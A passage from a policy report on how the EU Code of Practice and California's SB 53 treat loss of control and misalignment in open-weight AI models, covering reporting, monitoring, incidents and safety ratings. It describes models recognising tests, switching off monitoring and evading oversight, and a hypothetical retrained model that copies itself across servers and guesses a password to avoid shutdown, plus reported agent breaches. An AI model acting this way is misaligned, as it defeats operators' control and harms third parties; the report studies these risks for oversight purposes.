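Because the comparison applies to a single version of a model, a company might also claim the exemption early in training, while its new model is still weaker than a downloadable one. It would then need full security in place by the time its model surpassed the downloadable one. SB 53 has no such exemption for unreleased models, even if others have published stronger ones.

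### Should unverified alignment stop a release?

Nobody can yet verify that a highly capable model is aligned, partly because models can recognise tests. A developer can't correct downloaded copies, so this doubt is a stronger reason against publishing a model's weights than against hosting it.

This is partly an argument for waiting. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model has a serious hidden fault, and expects six months of hosted use to reveal such a fault 60 percent of the time. Waiting therefore has a 3 percent chance of preventing a faulty release. If such a release would cause $10 billion of harm, waiting is worth about $300 million, minus any harm the fault does during the hosted period. If the six months reveal no fault, the chance that the model has one falls to about 2 percent.

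A developer that insisted on certainty would never release a model, because the chance of a fault never reaches zero. The argument for caution has little force for a model that is too weak to evade anyone's control, since a fault in it would do limited harm. It is much stronger for a model that can work alone for long periods, copy itself and hide what it is doing. The Code's recitals similarly recognise a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but also call for measures in proportion to the risk.

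Supporters of open release often reply that models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what people can already download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later. The exemption in Commitment 6 rests on similar reasoning.

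The marginal-risk reply works well for misuse, because an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second, equally capable one. It works less well for misalignment, because each model can have its own hidden faults. A new model may therefore bring a danger that existing ones don't, especially if many companies adopt it. The reply also can't justify the first release at a new level of capability. And since nobody can withdraw earlier models, each release permanently raises the baseline risk that developers compare the next one against.

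Another reply is that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies. This is a serious consideration, and the Code lists concentration of power among the risks that signatories should consider. An organisation with its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign supplier that could raise prices, change the model or cut off access. But a model like Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs expensive hardware, so its release mostly gives power to companies, governments and well-funded laboratories. The benefit also depends on those organisations being able to control their copies, and publishing a misaligned model doesn't give them that control.

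Under the Code, this benefit can't simply offset the danger. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to find each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable, and it doesn't mention benefits. A developer could try to include benefits in its definition of "acceptable", but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

Supporters also point to defensive use and research. Security teams can run an open model on confidential code that they cannot send to an outside company, and researchers can study the model's faults. Tice and colleagues, for instance, used a model that O'Brien and colleagues published as their baseline, which saved them a training run of about 20,000 chip-hours.

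That model had only 6.9 billion parameters. Much of the research benefit may come from models too weak to pose a serious risk of loss of control, though some faults probably appear only in stronger ones. For security work, a developer can give vetted defenders early access to a powerful model before deciding whether to publish it. Defenders who need to work offline or retrain the model have a better case for getting the weights, but hidden misalignment could also harm them more, because they would be giving the model access to their most sensitive systems.

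## Reporting, monitoring and incidents once the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights must give the authorities a written account of the model, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. The Code and SB 53 both rely on the developer finding out what its model does, but the developer usually learns what downloaded copies do only if somebody tells it.

### The Model Report

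Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to proceed. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version explains why the signatory is proceeding. An open-weight developer should avoid this delay, because the AI Office would then see the test results only after people had downloaded the model.

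Since every signatory must assess loss of control, the report in the text by Samwald and colleagues has to include, for that risk:

- an estimate of the risk and a detailed justification for accepting it, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
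- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out
- the limitations of the safeguards
- the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other software.

Five samples may not reveal much about rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages 2 percent of its test tasks, five random samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including any sabotage. The developer must therefore add any records that materially affect the understanding of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

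When setting the conditions under which the justification fails, the developer of an open-weight model would do better to choose events it can detect from outside, such as the publication of an inexpensive method for making the model resist shutdown, or the spread of a retrained version that requests human approval less often. "Operators stop supervising the model closely" is a sensible condition for a hosted service, but a developer can't observe it in other people's copies.

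When one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, even if they involve only a similar model. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. For an open-weight developer, an unchanged published file would be weak grounds for claiming this exception if other people had since connected the model to better tools or published more capable versions of it, because the Code's definition of a model generally covers all versions that contribute to the risk.

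The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, which the signatory must publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The case for publishing is stronger with open weights, because the developer doesn't know the people who have to supervise the copies, and a public document may be the only way to reach them.

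### What California requires in writing

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model card, the technical description that usually accompanies published weights, is enough if it contains the required information. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) also requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks.

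The report covers loss of control only because the definition of catastrophic risk includes it. If the developer's framework requires an assessment of whether the model could evade control, the report must summarise the assessment and its results. The law doesn't require the report to include test transcripts, a description of the model's propensities or the conditions under which the developer would change its conclusions.

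SB 53 also has no clause requiring a developer to update its report when it learns something new about an unchanged model. Suppose a developer reports that its model accepts shutdown, and outsiders show six months later that it often doesn't. Under the Code, this would probably be a reason to update the Model Report. In California, the developer would mainly have to avoid repeating the claim, since SB 53 protects false statements only if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

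A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer that discovers a way its model can switch off monitoring software might want to redact the method on public-safety grounds. It should still disclose that the problem exists, because operators can't guard against a problem they don't know about.

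Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and are exempt from public-records requests. This duty continues after the developer publishes the weights, but it covers only the developer's own use. A company that sees its model evade oversight in its own data centre might have to tell the state in confidence, while thousands of outside operators run the same model without knowing about the incident.

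### Monitoring copies the developer can't see

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor models after release to find out whether the risk is still acceptable. They must take into account the eleven example methods it lists, but they don't have to use them all.

| Method | Does it work for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | Yes, if they choose to write in |
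| Anonymous reporting channels | Yes |
| Incident reporting forms | Yes |
| Bug bounties (payments for finding faults) | Yes |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Yes, and outsiders can also test retrained versions |
| Regular talks with affected groups | Yes |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes, for public activity |
| Supporting independent research | Yes |
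| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Only on hosted services |
| Collecting information about breaches of the usage rules | Partly, because the developer depends on other people's reports |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | No; the Code's example concerns models whose weights aren't public |

Most of the methods still work, but they mostly depend on somebody noticing a problem. A misaligned model may hide what it does, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the copies are behaving well.

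If the developer also runs the model as a service, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the hosted version. This also helps people with downloaded copies, because a fault in the hosted version is probably present in every unmodified copy. Monitoring the hosted version won't reveal faults introduced by other people's retraining. A developer could get some information about those faults through agreements with large companies that modify or run the model. The Code's recitals encourage this kind of cooperation.

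The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This makes sense for a hosted model, which nobody can use once the developer switches it off. But the wording leaves room for an open-weight developer to delete its download page and argue that its monitoring duty has ended, even though people are still running copies. The argument is weaker if other sites still offer the weights, and it fits badly with the Code's purpose of managing the risk.

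### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. This access covers the most capable version on the market, its step-by-step reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Public download is one way to provide access under the Code.

Publishing the weights generally meets the first two requirements, since anyone who runs the model can read any reasoning it writes out. It doesn't meet the third unless the developer also publishes the version with the fewest safeguards. During training, many developers make a "helpful-only" model that follows almost any instruction because they haven't yet taught it to refuse. A developer that has such a version but publishes only the finished model must still give evaluators the earlier one.

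If evaluators have to remove the refusals themselves, the retraining may change other behaviour as well, in which case they can't tell which faults were in the original. Publishing the helpful-only version would give evaluators access, but it would also give everyone else a model without refusals. Private access for selected evaluators, on the developer's own hardware if necessary, is usually the better choice.

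A free download may also fall short of "adequate free access" if the model needs hardware that few independent groups can afford. A developer of a very large model should consider providing computing time as well.

The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided they follow certain rules, such as not using their access in ways that endanger public safety. Its disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. That may be enough time to correct a fault in a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model can use the time to prepare a warning and a corrected version, but operators might not install the new version.

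### Deadlines for incidents

The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to. SB 53 covers a narrower range of events and has a general deadline of 15 days.

| Event | The Code: first report to the AI Office | SB 53: report to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is also a critical safety incident |
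| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its weights out of secure storage | 5 days | 15 days, if unauthorised access to the weights or their removal causes death or injury, or the event qualifies in another way |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if loss of control or another listed event caused it |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury from loss of control; damage to property alone counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised |
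| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

The Code's reporting deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. California's start when the developer discovers the incident. An open-weight developer may therefore report months after the harm without missing a deadline. However, signatories can't avoid reporting by ignoring incidents, because they must review sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell both users and companies that modify the model how to report problems.

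The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that produced the harmful behaviour. For a downloaded copy, the operator may be the only one who has those inputs. The developer must report to the best of its knowledge and record what is missing.

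An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. It is unclear how this applies when other operators are still running faulty copies. The developer might be able to do no more than issue a warning and a corrected version, but the AI Office could reasonably ask whether many operators had installed that version before accepting that the incident is over.

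In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the AI Act required a report on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face but may not require one for future incidents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required even that report. A signatory that is unsure whether it must report an incident should probably do so anyway, since the Code's recitals state that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

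### A copy that spreads

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A warehouse company in Rotterdam downloads it and uses a little computing power to retrain it for long scheduling jobs, rewarding it for finishing without interruption. On 1 June, shortly before a planned shutdown, the model installs copies of itself on 12 of the company's other servers. It then guesses a password and installs copies on three servers belonging to a customer.

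The company notices unusual traffic on 9 June and treats it as an ordinary break-in. On 12 June an engineer finds the model's files and describes the case on a public forum. The developer's staff read the post on 15 June, and the details make it likely that their model was involved.

The spread within the company's own servers may not be reportable. The Code defines self-exfiltration as the transfer of weights from "secure storage", and a file that anyone can download is hardly in secure storage. The company's retrained version might be, if the company kept it in a protected system. Breaking into the customer's servers is a cyberattack, so if the breach is serious, the developer has to send its first report by 20 June. If the incident is still unresolved, it has to send an update within four weeks of that report.

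The Code covers incidents to which the developer's model contributed indirectly, and the company used far too little compute to become a provider under the Commission's guidelines. The developer therefore has little basis to object that the model was no longer its own, and the company has no duty to report under the Code. The company may have a duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act if it is the provider of a high-risk AI system, which includes some systems used in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure.

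California probably requires no report at this point. Nobody has been hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the model did not deceive the developer. If the customer were a clinic and the intrusion injured a patient, the event could count as loss of control causing bodily injury. A developer that discovered this on 15 June would have until 30 June to report it, or 24 hours if the remaining copies put other patients in imminent danger. The warehouse company would have no duty to report in California either, though any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

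After the incident, the developer would have to reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable, and probably update its Model Report. If it published a substantially modified version of the model to correct the fault, California would also require a new transparency report.

A real case suggests that the developer in this example learned of the problem unusually quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only in September, although they were running under its control. The newspaper also mentions similar cases at Meta and Moonshot, which have published model weights. A developer with no access to the machines running its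 model could easily take longer than OpenAI to connect an incident to that model, or never do so.

### Penalties

Under section 22757.15 of SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

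The section sets no penalty for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, even though that developer must also publish a transparency report and report incidents. The state could try to use another law, since SB 53 doesn't limit existing remedies. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations, such as when one untested danger affects both the framework and the transparency report.

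The EU's AI Office can demand corrective steps as well as issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Its maximum fine is much larger than California's. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in the article, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

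That is less likely to be true for a company that releases its model's weights, because an order to withdraw them wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Fines and orders affecting the developer's next model may therefore matter more for open-weight developers.

Outsiders have limited ways to start a case. The AI Office has an anonymous tool for whistleblowers with a professional connection to a provider, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Its general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties. In the example above, the warehouse company could perhaps use the complaints channel, but its customer could not use the general tool to complain that the developer had failed to assess loss of control.

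### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, who describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. A request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 of the Act. It can start by downloading the published version of an open-weight model, but it would still need the developer's help to test the version with the fewest safeguards.

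The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

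A Commission spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. According to the article, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. This uncertainty could last longer for open-weight models, because the developer often won't know how much harm a copy of its model has done.

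Officials and legislators also disagree about whether the rules cover models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Gianmarco Gori points out that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models.

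An open-weight developer can't use this argument once it has published a model in the EU. It could try the argument for an incident during pre-release testing, but a signatory would be in a weak position because the Code's incident duties cover the model's entire lifecycle.

The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, considers that far too few. In July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Checking how a model behaves when other people run it takes more work than reading a developer's report, so a small office will probably rely heavily on what developers and outside researchers tell it.

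*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites Politico. Claims like those in the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more than SB 53's penalties because they don't depend on a company having broken a promise in its own framework.

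### Federal law and proposed amendments

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them would violate SB 53. This option covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to produce the framework and transparency reports that SB 53 requires.

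In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Both changes would help an open-weight developer find a fault while it could still withhold the model. Better monitoring of copies that people have already downloaded would need a separate rule, such as a duty on large operators to tell the original developer about serious incidents.

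## How to tell whether a developer treats misalignment substantively

A developer can mention loss of control in its safety framework without testing for it, or test for it without letting the result affect the release. Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives outsiders a quick way to tell these cases apart. The test below is original to this report, but each question draws on at least one clause of the Code. Readers can apply it to any safety framework or model card.

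1. Does the developer treat the model's own tendencies as a source of risk, apart from misuse?
2. Did it measure those tendencies as well as the model's capabilities?
3. Did it test the version it will publish, and versions that other people could make by retraining it?
4. Did it address the chance that the model behaves differently under test?
5. Has it stated a result that would stop it from publishing the weights?
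6. Did anyone independent check the work?

### What counts as an answer

A section headed "loss of control" doesn't cover the model's own tendencies if every example in it involves a malicious user. The developer also needs to state how it wants the model to behave, because a model is misaligned when it departs from that intended behaviour. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, signatories give the AI Office a model specification, which covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. If a developer has published nothing like this, outsiders can't tell which behaviour it would count as misaligned.

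The most useful measure of a tendency is how often the model does something its operator doesn't want without being asked to. Scores for autonomy or hacking measure capabilities, and refusal rates mostly measure resistance to misuse. The developer should report the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 60 tasks, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. If it misbehaves in none of 3,000, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

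The developer should run these tests on the weights that people will download, without the filters and system prompt of its own hosted service. It should then repeat them after both harmless and hostile retraining that takes little compute. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) supports this comparison because it requires signatories to report how scores differ between model versions and test settings.

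No developer can yet rule out that its model recognised a test, so a reader should look for an attempt to estimate how much this affects the results, such as a comparison between obvious tests and tests built from real work. The problem may be growing. OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed that credits The Decoder. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour can also make later cases harder to identify, which the Code gives as an example of a limitation that signatories should report. If a developer trains a model on a fault and reruns the test that found it, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to pass that test.

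A stopping rule should set a numerical threshold before the results come in and name who has the authority to enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Rules that depend on competitors are also weak. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. For open-weight models, such a rule could let one company's release justify the next.

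An outside check is most useful when the developer names the evaluator, and the evaluator tested the model's tendencies before release and was free to publish the results. Under Measure 7.4, signatories include any available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A list of partner organisations without any findings shows very little. An outside test for biological weapons knowledge, however good, is not a check on misalignment.

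### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 doesn't require any developer to measure propensities, test retrained versions or consider whether a model recognises when it is being tested. It covers the other three questions only in part, and only for large developers.

| Question | Main support in the Code | Does SB 53 require an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tendencies | Appendices 1.3.2 and 1.4, which list misalignment as a source of risk | Partly. The framework has to cover models that evade control, but not why they would |
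| Measured propensities | Measures 3.2 and 7.1 | No. The required thresholds concern capabilities |
| Published and retrained versions | The glossary's definition of "model"; Measures 5.1 and 7.1 | No. The report covers only versions that the developer itself deploys |
| Behaviour under test | The glossary's definitions of deception and external validity; Appendix 1.3.1 | No |
| A result that stops publication | Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 | Partly. The framework must describe thresholds and a review before deployment, but no result has to stop a release |
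| An independent check | Measure 7.4 and Appendix 3.5 | Partly. The developer must disclose how far outsiders took part, and the answer can be "not at all" |

California's SB 53 mentions deception during tests only to exclude it from its definition of a critical safety incident. The exclusion covers a model that deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The question about stopping publication also goes slightly further than the Code, which lets signatories leave propensities out of their risk tiers.

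### Four grades

The answers lead to one of four grades, which describe the published evidence about a particular model:

- **Absent:** the documents discuss only misuse, or no severe risks at all.
- **Named:** the documents identify misalignment or loss of control as a risk but contain no measurement of the model's tendencies.
- **Measured:** the documents show how often the version to be published displayed a relevant tendency, with enough detail about the test to interpret the figure.
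- **Able to change the decision:** the documents contain such a measurement, and the developer stated in advance a result that would stop or postpone publication of the weights.

A developer with a stopping rule but no measurement gets only "named", because nothing could trigger the rule. The answers about retraining, behaviour under test and outside checks don't affect the grade, but they show how far to trust it. A developer that tested only its original model, in obviously artificial settings and without outside help, could still get "measured", but its figure would be weak evidence of how other people's copies will behave.

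Because retraining can change a model's tendencies, a developer might decide to withhold the weights of every model above a certain level of autonomy, whatever the propensity tests show. This is stricter than a propensity threshold so, as the one exception, the developer should get the highest grade if it publishes the capability result and commits to withholding the weights. A promise to add safeguards at that level isn't enough if operators can remove them.

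A low grade doesn't prove that the developer did nothing, because the public may see only a summary of its Model Report. The AI Office can ask the same six questions about the full report, and under Measure 10.1 it can request the developer's records of key decisions.

A high grade can also mislead if the developer set its threshold very high. A reader should check how close the model came to the threshold and whether the developer has ever postponed a release because of it. A grade of "named" may be adequate for a model that is too weak to do much unsupervised, if the developer explains why.

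### An invented model card

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model called Heron with this paragraph in the model card:

> We treat loss of control as a severe risk. We examined whether Heron could pursue goals its operators do not intend, including through deception or power-seeking. Heron completed 31 percent of our autonomy tasks, below our alert level of 50 percent, and refused 98.7 percent of harmful requests. Our alignment team saw no evidence of deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Safety training reduces the remaining risk, and we consider Heron suitable for open release.

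The developer clearly treats Heron's own tendencies as a source of risk, since it mentions unintended goals, deception and power-seeking without any malicious user.

It gives two precise figures, but neither measures those tendencies. The 31 percent is a capability score, and the 98.7 percent shows how Heron responds to people who ask for harmful help. The only claim about Heron's tendencies is that the alignment team "saw no evidence" of bad behaviour. A reader can't tell whether the team ran 3,000 long tasks or chatted with the model for an afternoon.

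The developer doesn't specify which version it tested or mention any retrained versions. It even counts safety training as further reducing risk, although operators can remove that training cheaply. It also doesn't address whether Heron recognised the tests, so its paragraph would read the same if the model had behaved well only because it recognised them.

The developer sets an alert level of 50 percent but never explains what happens when a model reaches it. It might lead to a delay, a meeting or just an extra line in the model card. No finding about deception or power-seeking would have stopped the release. The developer's own team did all the work it describes, with no sign of an independent check.

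Heron's grade is "named", but the paragraph would probably meet SB 53's requirement to summarise this assessment and its results if the developer added that no outside evaluator took part.

Fairly small additions would raise the grade. For example, the developer would earn "measured" if it described its long maintenance tasks and reported that the version it was publishing had switched off monitoring in 6 of 2,000 of them. To reach the highest grade, it could commit before testing to postpone publication if this happened more than 10 times, or more than 40 times after retraining on ordinary company records. These additions are easy to write, but the developer would have to build the tasks, run them on several versions and accept that the results might delay its release.

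### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came largely from public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

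The table shows the results for five companies that have published weights, with their overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison. The numerical scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
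| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) have published weights too, but their grades mainly reflect their closed flagship models. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, NVIDIA or Xiaomi.

Of the six areas, existential safety is the closest to loss of control, which has no area of its own. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on misaligned models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. All five companies in the table failed it, and the highest grade for any company was a D+. In its summary, the institute reports that panel members found the industry's efforts, including Meta's loss-of-control provisions, "entirely inadequate". But in the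 detailed findings on this area, the phrase appears only as one reviewer's opinion of Anthropic's plan.

The index also gives limited credit for measuring propensities. Its risk-assessment indicators cover tests of dangerous capabilities, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' misalignment more openly than its peers did, but it still got an F for risk assessment. A developer could therefore earn "measured" on the test above and do badly in the index, or do fairly well in the index without measuring any propensities.

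Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for at least one indicator, whether developers stop fine-tuning from disabling safeguards. A company that hosts its model can control who fine-tunes it, but no known method reliably protects published weights from this. The objection doesn't explain the other low grades, because a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework or pay for outside tests.

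More seriously, the index can't easily separate poor safety work from poor disclosure, as the institute acknowledges. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so reviewers had less evidence about them. Companies that answered also got credit for it on one indicator. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the panel gained a member between editions, so small changes in a score may mean little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely particular models perform in use.

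### Ratings of frameworks and of behaviour

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, rated only the safety frameworks, but in far more detail. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, which has published the weights of some of its models. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so the low scores aren't only due to comparing a young industry with much older ones.

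Their findings on loss of control reflect the distinction between "named" and "measured". They call the safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks.

The paper acknowledges that its scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company will keep it. Scoring also required judgement, but each of the 780 scores was published with a quotation and the reasoning behind it, so readers can challenge individual decisions.

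Other assessors test the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a new rating of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Results varied widely, and open-weight models did worst. Ratings like this don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and assessors can run them on published weights without the developer's permission. But the ratings can't show whether the developer knew about the behaviour before release, or whether any result would have stopped it from publishing the weights.

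## Meta: from no loss-of-control category to an inferred rating

Meta has not signed the Code, so outsiders have to judge its approach to loss of control from its safety framework and model reports. An early version of its Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (Meta, 2025), omitted the risk. It covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its threat scenarios described what people might do with a model. Meta defended the short list as a way to focus on urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". Under that framework, a model would rate "absent" on the four grades above.

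### The April 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026 and added loss of control as a third category. According to Meta's announcement the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply to open releases, API access and closed models.

The new framework keeps three risk thresholds but changes both what triggers them and what follows.

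| Threshold | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Continue only with adequate safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". |
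| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

A model now reaches the upper thresholds more easily. It only has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being a material factor, whereas "uniquely enable" required it to be an essential controlling factor. The consequences sound milder because Meta has dropped the words "stop" and "do not release", but the practical change is smaller, since the 2025 framework also let Meta resume development or release a model once it had reduced the risk.

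For open weights, the most important words in the table are "in the planned deployment". If Meta found that it could make a model safe to host but not safe to publish, the framework would rule out publishing the weights but not hosting the model.

Meta defines loss of control as people becoming unable to steer, change, contain or switch off an AI system that could have a significant real-world impact, with no feasible way of recovering that ability. The Code's definition doesn't require the loss to be lasting and doesn't mention containment. Both differences matter for a published model, because nobody can contain it or correct its faults in every copy.

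Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first of its Muse models, says control could become infeasible because a model resists it, because people don't understand what the model is doing, or because regaining control is too costly or too hard to coordinate. Thousands of operators running copies of a faulty model would have this coordination problem even if the model never resisted anyone.

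### Two outcomes and two deferred ones

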